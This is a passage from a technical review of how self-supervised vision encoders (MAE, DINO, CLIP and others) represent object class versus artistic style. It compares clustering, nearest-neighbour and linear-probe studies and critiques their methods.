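Joint embedding ranks features by how well they withstand augmentation, while reconstruction ranks them by that measure multiplied by their variance. Let v be the variance of the useful feature and w the variance of the irrelevant one. With v = 4 and θ = 1, joint embedding keeps the useful feature whenever the disturbance a exceeds 0.25, however large w is. Reconstruction keeps it without any disturbance when w = 1, but requires a to exceed 4 when w = 16. The two methods require the same disturbance when w = v, and joint embedding requires less whenever w is greater than v.

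If rendition style is the irrelevant feature, joint embedding has the advantage when style accounts for much of the variation between images, provided that augmentation disturbs style at least a little. If augmentation doesn't disturb style at all (a = 0), style gets the highest possible score under joint embedding, and the encoder keeps it in preference to the useful feature. This agrees with the contrastive theories, in which the embedding keeps whatever augmentation leaves unchanged.

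Van Assel and colleagues measured the linear-probe accuracy of real encoders on images with pixelation, noise or zoom blur. Between the mildest and most severe levels, accuracy fell by an average of 25.1% for MAE, 10.5% for DINO and 12.4% for BYOL, another self-distillation method. The theory predicts this order when irrelevant variation is strong. These corruptions degrade an image without redrawing it, so the results may not carry over to cartoons or origami.

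A third family of methods, joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPA), hides part of an image, as MAE does, but predicts the embedding of the hidden part instead of its pixels. Masked prediction in latent space lets the encoder omit texture and colour but does not require it to. As *Predictive Closure* (2026) points out, the encoder produces both the predictor's input and its target. It can therefore satisfy the loss by recording style in both or by omitting it from both.

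The shape of the hidden region affects whether pixel or embedding targets give better class accuracy. In *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) trained small vision transformers on 100 ImageNet classes with each type of target. When they hid scattered patches, a linear probe reached 55.1% with pixel targets and 40.8% with embedding targets. When they hid four large blocks, it reached 59.8% with pixel targets and 64.3% with embedding targets. They argue that simple smoothing can fill in small gaps, so an encoder that sets its own targets can learn low-level features that are easy to predict, and that large gaps remove this shortcut. Across eight mask shapes with embedding targets, class accuracy tended to rise as the hidden content became harder to recover by smoothing, while a probe's accuracy at reconstructing pixels tended to fall.

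Training with embedding targets and large masks therefore seems to preserve class more than surface detail, which includes some of what distinguishes a painting from a photograph. But folded paper and simplified outlines are properties of large regions, and there is no obvious reason why large masks would cause an encoder to discard them.

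## Clustering and nearest-neighbour studies: which attribute dominates the embedding

In the four-image model, the attribute with the longer axis, class or style, dominates the embedding. On DomainNet, Shen and colleagues got opposite results for which attribute dominates, depending on how they made the estimates. Clustering and nearest-neighbour retrieval measure which attribute dominates in real encoders.

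### Clustering 26 datasets

Lowe and colleagues clustered embeddings of 26 datasets from encoders trained only on ImageNet. Some datasets contain ordinary photographs of familiar objects. The domain-shifted datasets show ImageNet's classes in altered form, for example as drawings or against a different background. Others contain new kinds of scene or fine-grained categories such as bird species. The far-out-of-domain group includes faces, textures, satellite images and tumour microscopy.

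The comparison covers models trained with cross-entropy, MoCo-v3, DINO, VICReg and MAE, using ResNet-50 and ViT-B where trained weights existed. MAE has two rows in the results because a vision transformer's embedding can naturally be either its summary token, which MAE's loss never trains directly, or the average of its patch outputs.

For most encoders, the researchers reduced the embeddings to 50 dimensions with UMAP, a non-linear method designed to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours. They then ran six clustering procedures. K-means assigns each point to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, and spectral clustering works on a graph of neighbouring points. Agglomerative clustering, which they ran twice, merges the closest groups until it reaches either the true number of classes or a distance threshold. Affinity propagation picks representative images, and HDBSCAN groups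 points in dense regions and sets isolated points aside. The researchers chose all settings on ImageNet training photographs and kept them for every other dataset.

They scored each result with adjusted mutual information:

AMI(U, V) = [MI(U, V) − E] / [½(H(U) + H(V)) − E].

Here U is the set of labels and V the set of clusters. H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify an image's label or cluster. MI is mutual information, the number of bits that an image's cluster reveals about its label. E is the mutual information that random clusters of the same sizes would have with the labels. Subtracting E corrects for chance, since many small clusters will partly match any set of labels.

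### Class and artform on ImageNet-R

The table gives the AMI between each encoder's clusters and ImageNet-R's class and artform labels, in per cent, averaged over the six procedures. The last two columns give the scores after fine-tuning on ImageNet's class labels.

| Network | Pretraining | Class | Artform | Class, fine-tuned | Artform, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Cross-entropy | 34 | 19 | – | – |
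| ResNet-50 | MoCo-v3 | 26 | 19 | 35 | 18 |
| ResNet-50 | DINO | 18 | 24 | 34 | 18 |
| ResNet-50 | VICReg | 20 | 23 | 33 | 19 |
| ViT-B | Cross-entropy | 38 | 19 | – | – |
| ViT-B | MoCo-v3 | 26 | 25 | 44 | 18 |
| ViT-B | DINO | 33 | 23 | 43 | 18 |
| ViT-B | MAE, summary token | 10 | 16 | – | – |
| ViT-B | MAE, patch average | 10 | 19 | 44 | 18 |

Before fine-tuning, training with cross-entropy produces the clusters that best match class on both ResNet-50 and ViT-B. The clusters from DINO and VICReg on ResNet-50 match artform better than class, as do those from MAE. Switching DINO from ResNet-50 to ViT-B raises its class score from 18 to 33 but barely changes its artform score.

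The class and artform columns are not on the same scale, because ImageNet-R has far fewer artforms than classes. With 200 equal clusters and 16 equally common artforms, the artform score would be only about 69% even if every cluster contained a single artform (4 bits of mutual information divided by a mean entropy of 5.8 bits). A perfect match to the 200 classes would score 100%. A class score of 34 beside an artform score of 19 therefore overstates how much more closely the clusters follow class. Where the artform score is higher despite its lower maximum, as with DINO on ResNet-50, the clusters follow artform more closely. Comparisons down a column avoid this problem.

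ImageNet-Sketch shows ImageNet's 1,000 classes only as sketches, so style varies much less than in ImageNet-R and should interfere less with clustering by class. Self-supervised encoders trail cross-entropy on both datasets, but by 4 or 5 points more on ImageNet-R in all five comparisons. The gaps on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R are 1 and 5 points for DINO on ViT-B, 7 and 12 for MoCo-v3 on ViT-B, 4 and 8 for MoCo-v3 on ResNet-50, 12 and 16 for DINO on ResNet-50, and 9 and 14 for VICReg. This is what one would expect if mixing styles makes self-supervised clusters match class less closely. Style may not be the only cause, though, because the datasets also differ in their images and number of classes, and raw pixels score 9% on ImageNet-Sketch but 2% on ImageNet-R.

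### Is there a trade-off?

Lowe and colleagues conclude that embeddings that group images by class generally do not group them by artform, and vice versa. They note two exceptions, MoCo-v3 and DINO on ViT-B, which capture both.

The definition of AMI explains part of this pattern, but it doesn't make the two scores add up to a fixed total. Suppose there are two classes and two styles in equal numbers. Clustering by class scores 1 on class and 0 on style. Clustering into all four combinations gives 1 bit of information about each attribute. Each set of labels has an entropy of 1 bit and the clusters have 2 bits, so dividing by the mean of these entropies gives a score of 1/1.5, or about 0.67, on both attributes before the correction for chance. The score is below 1 because the clusters are finer than either set of labels. Lowe and colleagues use a variant elsewhere that divides by the entropy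 of the labels alone, which would give the four-way partition a score of 1 on both.

The number of clusters also limits how much a clustering can capture about class and artform together. If the two were independent, 200 equal clusters could carry at most 7.6 bits about them in total. Under the same assumptions as before, the best class score in the table (44) and the best artform score (25) would together need roughly 5 bits. No encoder achieves both scores, but this limit does not rule it out.

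The evidence for a trade-off between class and artform scores is mixed across encoders. DINO on ViT-B beats MoCo-v3 on ResNet-50 on both, while MAE scores low on both. The correlation between the two scores is −0.61 across the seven encoders other than MAE, which is weak evidence from so few points, and it changes to +0.19 when the two MAE rows are included.

The tumour images in BreakHis also have several labels each, and the encoders whose clusters match tumour type better also match the microscope's magnification better. On ResNet-50, DINO scores 22% for tumour type and 35% for magnification, compared with 12% and 23% for cross-entropy. Fine-tuning lowers DINO's scores to 11% and 18%.

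The before-and-after comparison on ImageNet-R is better evidence because it holds the network and the original pretraining fixed. Fine-tuning raises the class score and lowers the artform score in all six cases. The drop in the artform score ranges from 1 point for MAE to 7 points for MoCo-v3 on ViT-B. Training on class labels therefore seems to arrange the embeddings less by artform and more by class, but the data don't establish a general rule that more of one means less of the other.

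All the fine-tuned encoders score 18 or 19 for artform, close to the 19 of the cross-entropy encoders. Some of this score may reflect class rather than style, because class and artform are correlated in ImageNet-R.

### How much weight the scores can bear

The ranking of encoders by class score is the same under all six clustering procedures. On ResNet-50, the order from best to worst is cross-entropy, MoCo-v3, VICReg and DINO. On ViT-B, it is cross-entropy, DINO, MoCo-v3 and MAE. The scores vary more, with DINO on ResNet-50 scoring 23% on class with spectral clustering and 13% with HDBSCAN. That gap is larger than the whole range of artform scores, which runs from 16 to 25. Only one dataset is labelled by artform, so a difference of one or two points in artform score means little.

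UMAP also complicates the link between AMI and distance. It preserves neighbourhoods but may distort larger distances, so two styles separated by a small but clean gap can end up as far apart as two separated by a wide one. The scores therefore reflect which images are neighbours more than how far apart the classes and styles are in the original embedding. UMAP worked poorly on MAE's embeddings, so the researchers mostly used a linear reduction for those. They tuned every procedure to recover ImageNet's class labels, which may bias the method towards class over artform.

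### Effects of distance from ImageNet

Before fine-tuning, the self-supervised encoders other than MAE scored on average 7.5 points below encoders trained with cross-entropy on domain-shifted datasets and 4.1 points above them on far-out-of-domain ones. Fine-tuning raised their domain-shifted scores by 8.1 points and lowered their far-out-of-domain scores by 5.8, while MAE improved on every group of datasets.

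The 8.1 figure is an average over quite different shifts. Gains on renditions were above that average, at about 13 points on ImageNet-R and 9 on ImageNet-Sketch. On photographs with the background removed, the average score fell by about 1 point, and with ViT-B, MoCo-v3 lost 9 points and DINO lost 15.

Among the far-out-of-domain datasets, the one labelled by texture has the labels closest to rendition style. Fine-tuning reduced DINO's score there from 58% to 45% on ViT-B, and MoCo-v3's from 55% to 48%. Scores were lower still on the dataset of house numbers, where nearly every encoder scored below 15%. Lowe and colleagues inspected the clusters and found that they followed the colour and font of the digits more than which digit was shown. An encoder can therefore score low against one set of labels while still grouping images consistently by another attribute.

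Lowe and colleagues also tested the influence of backgrounds. When they showed the encoders only the background of each photograph, the clusters from the ResNet-50 trained with cross-entropy matched the class labels better than those from the self-supervised versions, so it evidently encoded more about backgrounds. But when they pasted objects onto backgrounds from random classes, its score fell by 11 points, while the scores of the self-supervised versions fell by 12 to 18. They suggest that class labels teach an encoder to prioritise the foreground.

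### Shape, colour, texture and count

Artforms such as embroidery and photography differ in texture, colour and often outline, so an artform score cannot be used to tell which of these properties an encoder responds to. *No Representation Rules Them All in Category Discovery* (Vaze, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2023) separates four properties with Clevr-4, a set of computer-rendered scenes of simple objects. Each scene has one of ten shapes, ten textures, ten colours and ten object counts, chosen independently.

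They ran k-means on the embeddings of ten pretrained encoders and matched the clusters to each set of labels to maximise agreement. The table shows the percentage of images in the correct cluster for six of the encoders. Random clusters would score a little over 10%. DINOv2, a successor to DINO, learned from 142 million images.

| Encoder | Shape | Colour | Texture | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
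| Cross-entropy, ResNet-50 | 76.8 | 15.2 | 13.2 | 12.9 |
| MoCo-v2, ResNet-50 | 77.5 | 12.3 | 13.0 | 18.8 |
| DINO, ViT-B | 86.2 | 11.5 | 16.0 | 13.0 |
| MAE, ViT-B | 13.5 | 64.7 | 15.1 | 13.9 |
| CLIP, ViT-B | 78.7 | 12.3 | 12.4 | 17.9 |
| DINOv2, ViT-B | 98.1 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 12.8 |

Every encoder except MAE groups the scenes by shape. Vaze and colleagues point out that this conflicts with earlier findings that ImageNet classifiers rely on texture. MAE groups by colour, which fits its task of reconstructing pixels. Grouping by colour may also explain its low scores on ImageNet-R, because colour-based clusters would match neither the object classes nor the artforms well.

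DINOv2 may still encode colour despite the near-chance scores. Vaze and colleagues note that a single clustering cannot align with more than one of these sets of labels. Ten clusters can carry at most 3.3 bits of information, and a perfect match to ten equally common shapes uses all of that capacity. On Clevr-4, a clustering that closely follows one attribute therefore scores near chance on the others, even if the embedding also encodes them.

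The preference affects later learning. Vaze and colleagues used a method that trains an encoder further with labels for only half the categories, then groups the rest. Starting from DINOv2, it reached 99.9% on shape but 87.4% on colour. A small network with no pretraining reached 96.7% on colour.

An encoder that groups images mainly by shape should be better at matching a sketch to a photograph, since a sketch usually keeps the object's outline. Grouping by shape should help less with origami, which changes the outline. Clevr-4 can't be used to test either prediction, because all of its images come from the same rendering software.

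### Encoders trained on web-scale data

The encoders in the ImageNet-R comparison learned mostly from photographs. CLIP and DINOv2 had far larger training sets. Three studies from 2026 compare how encoders like these arrange artistic images. All three propose methods for separating style from content and test unmodified encoders as a baseline.

In *Contrastive-Augmented Flow Matching for Style-Content Disentanglement*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) test retrieval on synthetic pictures of 3,000 scenes in 51 artistic styles. They also use real collections: ImageNet, WikiArt (paintings labelled by style), the full DomainNet (345 object classes in six domains) and a set of textures. The table gives the percentage of images whose nearest neighbour has the same label. ALIGN, like CLIP, learned from image-text pairs.

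| Label to match | DINOv2 | ALIGN | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic pictures: scene | 70.2 | 68.6 | 58.9 |
| Synthetic pictures: style | 27.4 | 38.8 | 39.6 |
| ImageNet: class | 76.3 | 62.9 | 70.1 |
| WikiArt: style | 51.6 | 59.5 | 68.1 |
| DomainNet: class | 61.0 | 60.5 | 64.4 |
| DomainNet: domain | 81.9 | 88.2 | 86.6 |
| Textures | 75.8 | 74.7 | 74.7 |

On the synthetic pictures, DINOv2 is best at matching scenes and worst at matching styles, which Li and colleagues attribute to a known bias towards content. But the deficit depends on what "style" means. DINOv2 trails CLIP by 16.5 points on WikiArt's painting styles and by only 4.7 on DomainNet's domains, and it is slightly ahead on textures. It seems to preserve the difference between a sketch and a photograph better than the difference between two schools of painting.

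Li and colleagues cluster embeddings of the synthetic pictures with k-means and score the clusters by normalised mutual information, which resembles AMI but has no correction for chance. DINOv2 scores 0.62 on scene and 0.15 on style. CLIP scores 0.37 on scene and 0.58 on style, even though its nearest neighbours match scene more often than style. These two CLIP results can both hold because a nearest neighbour depends on the single closest image, which may be the same scene in a similar style, while clusters depend on broad groupings, and each style covers far more pictures than each scene does. The numbers of scenes and styles also affect the scores, so comparing encoders on one attribute is safer than comparing attributes within one encoder.

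*StyleDecoupler* (Jia, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) makes the stronger claim that CLIP encodes both content and style, while encoders trained only on images suppress style. Its method uses DINOv2 as a reference for content and subtracts what DINOv2 shares with CLIP. In retrieval on WikiArt, the top result is correct for 40.0% of queries with DINOv2, 45.8% with MoCo-v3, 58.4% with CLIP and 58.5% with SigLIP. On WeART, the paper's own collection of 280,000 artworks, the figures are 36.4%, 37.3%, 66.8% and 66.4%, in the same order. K-means clusters match WikiArt's artists with 28.6% accuracy for DINOv2 and 36.1% for CLIP.

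These results give the same ranking as those of Li and colleagues. The gap between CLIP and DINOv2 on WikiArt is also similar in the two studies, at 18.4 and 16.5 points, although the absolute scores differ. DINOv2's lower score does not mean that it suppresses style, since it still finds a correct match for two queries in five, though subject matter may help because painters often return to the same subjects. Jia and colleagues' explanation, strong augmentation, is also doubtful, because cropping and recolouring leave much of a painting's style intact. CLIP may score higher because its training captions name artists and media, or because its training data included more art.

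Their ablation only weakly supports treating DINOv2 as a pure content reference. Subtracting the DINOv2 component, once trained to align with CLIP's space, raises CLIP's WikiArt score from 58.4% to 60.8% and its WeART score from 66.8% to 67.2%. Adding GPT-4o's text descriptions of style without any subtraction raises the scores more, to 62.1% and 68.5%. The small gains from subtraction suggest that the shared component contains more content than style, though it may still contain some style.

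The paper on the object-insertion method that leaked people from the background compares four unmodified encoders by cosine similarity. It calculates a style margin, which is an image's similarity to one that shares its style but not its content, minus its similarity to one that shares its content but not its style. A positive margin means that style dominates. The margin was −0.032 for DINOv3, −0.102 for CLIP and −0.168 for SigLIP 2, a later version of SigLIP. Even CSD, an encoder trained specifically to describe style, had a margin of −0.071. The paper concludes that DINOv3 captures more style-related similarity than the other encoders. This only appears to contradict the two studies above, because all four margins favour content.

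The choice of layer seems to explain DINOv3's advantage. The researchers also report its style margin at two depths. The margin is −0.028 at layers 12 to 14, close to the figure in the comparison, but −0.257 at layers 18 to 20, lower than that of any other encoder tested. In the comparison, DINOv3's average similarity for images that share only style is 0.871 in one test and 0.660 in another, while the other encoders' values differ by no more than 0.004 between the two tests. The most likely reason is that the DINOv3 figures come from middle layers in the style test and late layers in the content test.

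Read this way, the three studies largely agree. The later layers of the DINO family place images of the same content close together, and CLIP gives artistic style more weight in most of these tests. DINOv3's middle layers are more balanced but separate neither attribute well, and their corresponding content margin is only +0.024. The evidence does conflict with the claim that encoders trained only on images discard style. With raw DINOv2 embeddings, the nearest neighbour of a DomainNet image comes from the same domain 82% of the time. A trained probe may also recover style that raw distances understate.

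## Linear probe studies: whether class and style can both be read out

A linear probe can detect style even where distances between embeddings mostly follow class. Probes are therefore better than clustering at showing what information an embedding contains, though not at showing how that information got there.

### Detecting altered images

*Substance or Style* (Rashtchian, Herrmann and colleagues, 2023) tested six frozen encoders on identifying how someone has altered an image, a task unrelated to naming objects. One motive was content moderation, since people blur, recolour or restyle forbidden pictures to get them past a filter. A platform may want to detect the alteration as well as recognise the picture despite it.

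The researchers applied 30 transformations to ImageNet images, including noise, blurring, overlaid text and neural style transfer, which repaints an image in the style of another picture. They used a probe to predict, from the embedding alone, which transformation had been applied, if any. The main probe was a small network with one hidden layer, which is more powerful than a linear probe, but linear probes showed the same trends.

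A second task tests whether the probe can recognise transformations missing from its training data. The probe trains on only some members of each of nine transformation categories. The style category contains 13 styles, six for training and seven held out. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Chance is about 3% for the 30 known transformations and 10% for the held-out ones. CAN combines masking, contrastive learning and noise prediction.

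| Encoder | 30 known transformations | Held-out noise | Held-out styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAN | 98.3 | 86.3 | 49.3 |
| MAE | 97.7 | 94.7 | 28.9 |
| SimCLR | 93.1 | 59.6 | 54.3 |
| CLIP | 96.5 | 76.6 | 86.2 |
| ALIGN | 96.7 | 85.7 | 69.6 |
| Cross-entropy | 94.1 | 61.1 | 41.9 |

All six embeddings contain enough information to identify nearly all the known transformations. The two encoders trained by masking do best on these, while the two trained on captions do best on unfamiliar styles. SimCLR has the lowest score on the known transformations, mainly because of colour. Its probe labelled 45% of hue-shifted images as unaltered, which is expected after training with strong colour distortion. But it detected blurring about as well as the other encoders' probes, even though SimCLR's training also blurs images.

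Part of the explanation is that SimCLR's loss acts on a 128-number output computed from the embedding, which users normally discard, rather than on the embedding itself. A linear probe identified 72.2% of the known transformations from that output and 88.2% from the 1,024-number embedding. The theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues, in which a contrastive encoder discards whatever augmentation changes, concerns the output, so the embedding that people use can keep information that the output loses.

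An encoder can record a style even if a probe scores poorly when that style is held out of its training. Two of the held-out styles imitate photographs of pasta and of a bonfire, and MAE's probe recognised them as style transfer less than 1% of the time. Both also appear among the 30 known transformations, where MAE's overall accuracy is 97.7%. Even if every error in that task fell on these two styles, the probe would have identified them about 64% of the time. MAE's embedding therefore records both styles, but not in a way that a probe trained on six other styles can use. SimCLR has a similar weakness with van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. Its probe recognised the style almost every time when the images came from the style-transfer network used in training, but only 5.9% of the time when they came from a different network. CLIP's probe recognised it 91.3% of the time with the different network.

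CAN, MAE and SimCLR share a network design and a set of 300 million training images, so differences among them probably come from the training objective. CLIP and ALIGN used different images and also learned from captions, and either difference could explain their advantage on styles. The cross-entropy encoder learned only from ImageNet, a much smaller dataset.

Rashtchian and colleagues also trained probes with two outputs, one for object class and one for the transformation, both reading the same hidden layer. Adding the second output changed class accuracy on unaltered images by at most 0.35 points for any encoder. They conclude that information about transformations does not interfere with information about objects, and that the encoders' robustness does not come from invariance. The first conclusion is well supported, but the evidence for the second is less direct because the probes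 were trained on both altered and unaltered images. A classifier trained only on photographs might do worse on the altered images.

### Why class is easier to read from some encoders

In those experiments MAE had the lowest class accuracy, at about 70%. In *Objectives Matter*, Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues (2023) investigated why by comparing ViT-B networks trained on ImageNet without labels. A linear probe on the last layer's summary token reached 77.8% accuracy for DINO, 76.3% for MoCo-v3 and 67.7% for MAE.

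MAE's embedding may contain class information in a form that no linear probe can recover. A three-layer probe improved MAE's accuracy, but by only 1.3 points. Deeper probes improved accuracy by less than half a point for DINO and MoCo-v3.

Another possible explanation is that the class information sits in earlier layers. Giving the linear probe the summary tokens of all layers raised MAE's accuracy to 70.1% and slightly lowered that of the other two models. MAE therefore spreads class information across its layers, while the joint-embedding methods concentrate it in the final ones. But using all layers closes only about a quarter of the gap between MAE and DINO.

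Some of the rest may come from information other than class in MAE's embedding. Shekhar and colleagues trained an image generator that receives only an embedding, then drew several samples from each one. Any feature that stays constant across samples must therefore be in the embedding. Objects generated from DINO and MoCo-v3 embeddings faced either way, so those embeddings probably don't record orientation. Objects generated from MAE embeddings always faced the same way as in the source image, so MAE evidently keeps orientation, which doesn't help to classify an object.

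Fine-tuning on class labels removes much of this difference. After fine-tuning, adding earlier layers to a linear probe on MAE's last layer does not improve it, and the generated objects face either way. The fine-tuned MAE also resembles MoCo-v3 before fine-tuning, on a measure that compares which images each network represents as similar. This fits the clustering results of Lowe and colleagues, in which fine-tuning raised MAE's class score on ImageNet-R from 10% to 44%.

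These experiments use ordinary photographs, so they explain how well a linear probe can read out class, but not style. Although MAE did poorly on the class probe, it was better than MoCo-v3 at locating objects in a scene when both encoders were frozen, so it is not a poor encoder in general.

### The Toronto class and style probes

Thirteen styles are too few to establish whether an encoder represents style in general. The University of Toronto's *Probing vision transformers across abstraction and style* uses 1,000. According to the University of Toronto's *Zero-shot style transfer and content/style probing*, the researchers took ten photographs of each of 100 kinds of object and repainted every photograph in the style of each of 1,000 paintings from a collection called ArtBench, producing a million images. Each painting counts as one style, and class and style are independent because every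 photograph appears in every style.

The repainting method is adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN). It passes the photograph and the painting through part of VGG-19, a convolutional network whose channels each respond to some visual pattern at every position in the image. For each channel it computes

x′ = σ(s) · (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + μ(s),

where x is the channel's response to the photograph, s its response to the painting, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over positions. A decoder network turns the adjusted responses back into an image. The places where a channel responds strongly or weakly still come from the photograph, while its average level and spread come from the painting. "Style" in this study therefore amounts to two numbers per channel.

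The researchers tested five frozen ViT-B encoders: one trained with cross-entropy, CLIP, DINOv3, MAE and BEiT3, which learned by masked prediction on images and text. At each of the 12 layers, they took the 768-number summary token and trained two linear maps on it, called heads, one for object class and one for style. Each head had 256 outputs.

Training a head means adjusting it until images with the same label have similar outputs. For each pair of images in a batch of 512, the method converts the cosine between their outputs into a probability p that the labels match:

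p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(e^t · cosine + b))),

where t and b are learned constants. The loss is −0.75 (1 − p) log p for a matching pair and −0.25 p log(1 − p) for a non-matching one. The factors (1 − p) and p reduce the influence of pairs that the head already gets right. Because each image has 15 matches in its batch and 496 non-matches, the method averages the two kinds of pair separately. Like SigLIP's loss, this one judges each pair on its own.

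For testing, the researchers held out either two of the ten photographs of each kind of object or 20% of the styles, then checked whether an image's nearest neighbour had the same label. To succeed on held-out styles, a head must group images by paintings that were not in its training data, so it cannot rely on memorised templates.

In the late layers of all five encoders, the nearest neighbour in the raw embedding had the right style less than 1% of the time. With the 256-output style head, this rose to about 88%. Class was already easy to retrieve from the same token.

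The raw figure is so low partly because the researchers rendered each photograph in hundreds of styles. If content dominates the embedding, an image's nearest neighbour will nearly always be the same photograph in the wrong style. Li and colleagues found a much higher raw score for CLIP, 39.6%, on pictures in 51 styles, where far fewer other images showed the same scene.

A linear head can reverse the result. Suppose two photographs of different objects are 6 apart along a class direction, and two styles are 1 apart along a perpendicular style direction. A copy of the query in the other style is then at distance 1, and the other photograph in the query's style is at distance 6, so the nearest neighbour has the wrong style. If the head multiplies the class coordinate by 0.1, the second distance falls to 0.6 and the nearest neighbour has the right style. Class can therefore dominate distances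 in the embedding even when a linear probe predicts style accurately.

The same example can explain the head's remaining errors. If two paintings have styles only 0.3 apart, the query's copy in the wrong style is again closer than the other object, which is 0.6 away. The error falls within the query's own class because the head has shrunk the class direction without removing it. The University of Toronto researchers found that a larger share of the style head's errors fell within the query's class as they used deeper layers and larger heads. They interpret this as content leaking into the style output. Deeper layers could have this effect if class is more dominant in them, and a larger head may keep more directions that carry class.

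The share of errors that fall within the class can rise even as their number falls. For example, if a small head made 60 errors in 100 queries and 20% of them were within the class, that would be 12 within-class errors. If a larger head made 12 errors and half were within the class, that would be only 6.

Style also seems to affect the class output. In a gallery of 30 mistakes by DINOv3's class head, 21 of the wrong neighbours share the query's style. For example, a query showing broccoli returns a lobster in the same style. The researchers selected these examples, so they illustrate the problem but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

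Because both heads train on a mixture of styles, their accuracy is not evidence of a class direction shared across styles. The two heads may also use overlapping directions. Only a test that deletes one attribute's subspace can rule this out. Low raw style retrieval does not predict recognition across styles either. It was below 1% for both DINOv3 and MAE, but in the University of Toronto's *Visual abstraction and neural representations*, DINOv3 matched line drawings by category 97.9% of the time and MAE only 25.5%.

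### Style in real paintings

In real art, style is correlated with subject matter and with individual painters. Ashton (2026), in *Style or Signature?*, assigned 320 paintings to four movements by a majority vote of their five nearest neighbours in CLIP's raw embeddings, with 87% accuracy against 25% by chance. This is compatible with the Toronto figure of under 1% because there are four labels instead of 1,000, no painting has copies in other styles, and subject matter can help, since Impressionist landscapes depict different things from Cubist still lifes.

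Some of the accuracy also comes from recognising the painter. When Ashton excluded other works by the same artist from the vote, accuracy fell to 77%. It fell by 4 points for Impressionism and by 20 points for Surrealism, to 51%. Surrealism also had the lowest score of the four movements when Ashton used DINOv2, a larger CLIP model or a ResNet-50 trained with cross-entropy. Ashton suggests that a shared idea unites the Surrealists more than a shared appearance does.

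The Toronto grid avoids these confounds, but it defines style more narrowly. Its style head has to match the channel statistics of a single painting. An encoder could make that easy without grouping together paintings from the same movement or sketches in the same medium.

### Could random features pass the same test?

In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue more generally that a linear probe can succeed on an untrained network if the network has enough outputs. Success alone is therefore not evidence that training gave the embedding any particular structure.

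Their argument starts from a property of the image, such as an object's position, written as a weighted average over all possible random features:

z(x) = E[β(ω) ψ_ω(x)].

Here ψ_ω(x) is the response of random feature ω to image x, and β(ω) is a fixed weight. An untrained network with d outputs provides a random sample of d such features, and a linear probe can supply the weights. The average over the sample then approximates the full average with an expected squared error of at most K²R²/d, where K is the largest possible response and R measures how complicated the property is as a function of the image. Increasing d can make the error as small as one likes, without training the network. The theorem doesn't establish whether 768 outputs are enough for a given property, because that depends on R.

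High probe accuracy is therefore compatible with two kinds of embedding. In what Kutluozen and colleagues call a linear world model, the probed properties, or factors, account for most of the embedding's variance. In a kernel machine, a probe can read the factors just as well, but most of the variance comes from other sources. Kutluozen and colleagues propose three measurements to distinguish the two.

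*Reverse predictivity* runs the regression backwards, predicting the embedding from the factors. The score is the share of the embedding's total variance that the factors explain linearly. If an embedding contains two factors and 98 unrelated numbers, all with variance 1, a forward probe recovers both factors perfectly, but the reverse score is only 2/100. Since r independent factors can explain at most r directions, the researchers also divide the score by a ceiling, the share of variance in the embedding's r largest principal components.

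*Spectral concentration* measures whether the factors occupy the leading directions, regardless of how much variance those directions carry. It rescales the r largest principal components to equal variance, then averages the share of each one's variance that is linear in the factors.

*Transfer across styles* means fitting a probe on images in one style and applying it to images in another. Of the three measurements, this one is the most directly relevant to robustness.

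In a simulation with two factors and 1,024 outputs, forward probes recovered the factors perfectly from both trained and untrained networks. Reverse predictivity was about 0.2 for the untrained network, 0.79 for a trained one, and 0.99 when training also penalised large weights.

However, low scores on the first two measurements do not necessarily mean that a classifier will fail under distribution shift. In the original two-dimensional example, the photo-trained boundary transfers perfectly, yet class explains only 10% of the variance and its spectral concentration is zero, because the leading direction is pure style. Both measurements reflect how much class dominates the representation more closely than whether class has a direction shared across styles, which is what transfer requires.

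### SVG-World and its two styles

To apply the three measurements to real encoders, Kutluozen and colleagues built SVG-World, a set of computer-drawn scenes, each with four people and two animals. The program can draw the same layout in two visual styles, AquaWorld and WestWorld, and the set has 10,000 images in each style. The probes predict the horizontal position and depth of each figure, 12 numbers in total.

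The table gives the result for each pretrained encoder, followed by that for an untrained network of the same design. DeiT is a vision transformer trained with cross-entropy. The last column is the correlation between true positions and the predictions of a probe fitted on images in the other style.

| Encoder | Position R², same style | Reverse score, share of ceiling | Spectral concentration | Cross-style correlation |
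|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, ViT-B | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv2, ViT-B | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.26 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
| DeiT, ViT-B | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.23 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP, ViT-B | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.40 / 0.35 | 0.27 / 0.46 |

Position can be read out of the untrained transformers well enough that the objection matters at practical sizes, but pretraining still makes a difference. On reverse predictivity and spectral concentration, the pretrained transformers score far above their untrained copies but far below the maximum of 1. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that pretraining adds structure to a rich set of features without making the factors dominant.

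The cross-style results are more mixed. Pretraining clearly helps DINOv3, DINOv2 and DeiT, but an untrained CLIP network transfers almost as well as the trained one, and an untrained ResNet-50 transfers better than its trained version. The ResNet comparison is less reliable because the network's normalisation layers had not been calibrated.

Even DINOv3's transfer between styles is modest. The researchers centred each style's embeddings on their own mean before applying the probe, so the test ignores any constant offset between styles and compares only directions. After they also rescaled the predictions using half of the target images, DINOv3's R² was 0.16 when transferring one way and 0.31 the other way.

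The other columns also call for caution, because a high score on either position decoding or reverse predictivity can come from the simplicity of the scenes. A linear probe on the raw images, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, predicts position with an R² of 0.995. The pixels also reach 0.42 of their ceiling on reverse predictivity, more than any transformer in the table.

SVG-World also provides little evidence about class, because its probed factors are all positions and the kinds of object are fixed within each style. AquaWorld has a dolphin and a turtle where WestWorld has two horses, so changing the style also changes some of the objects.

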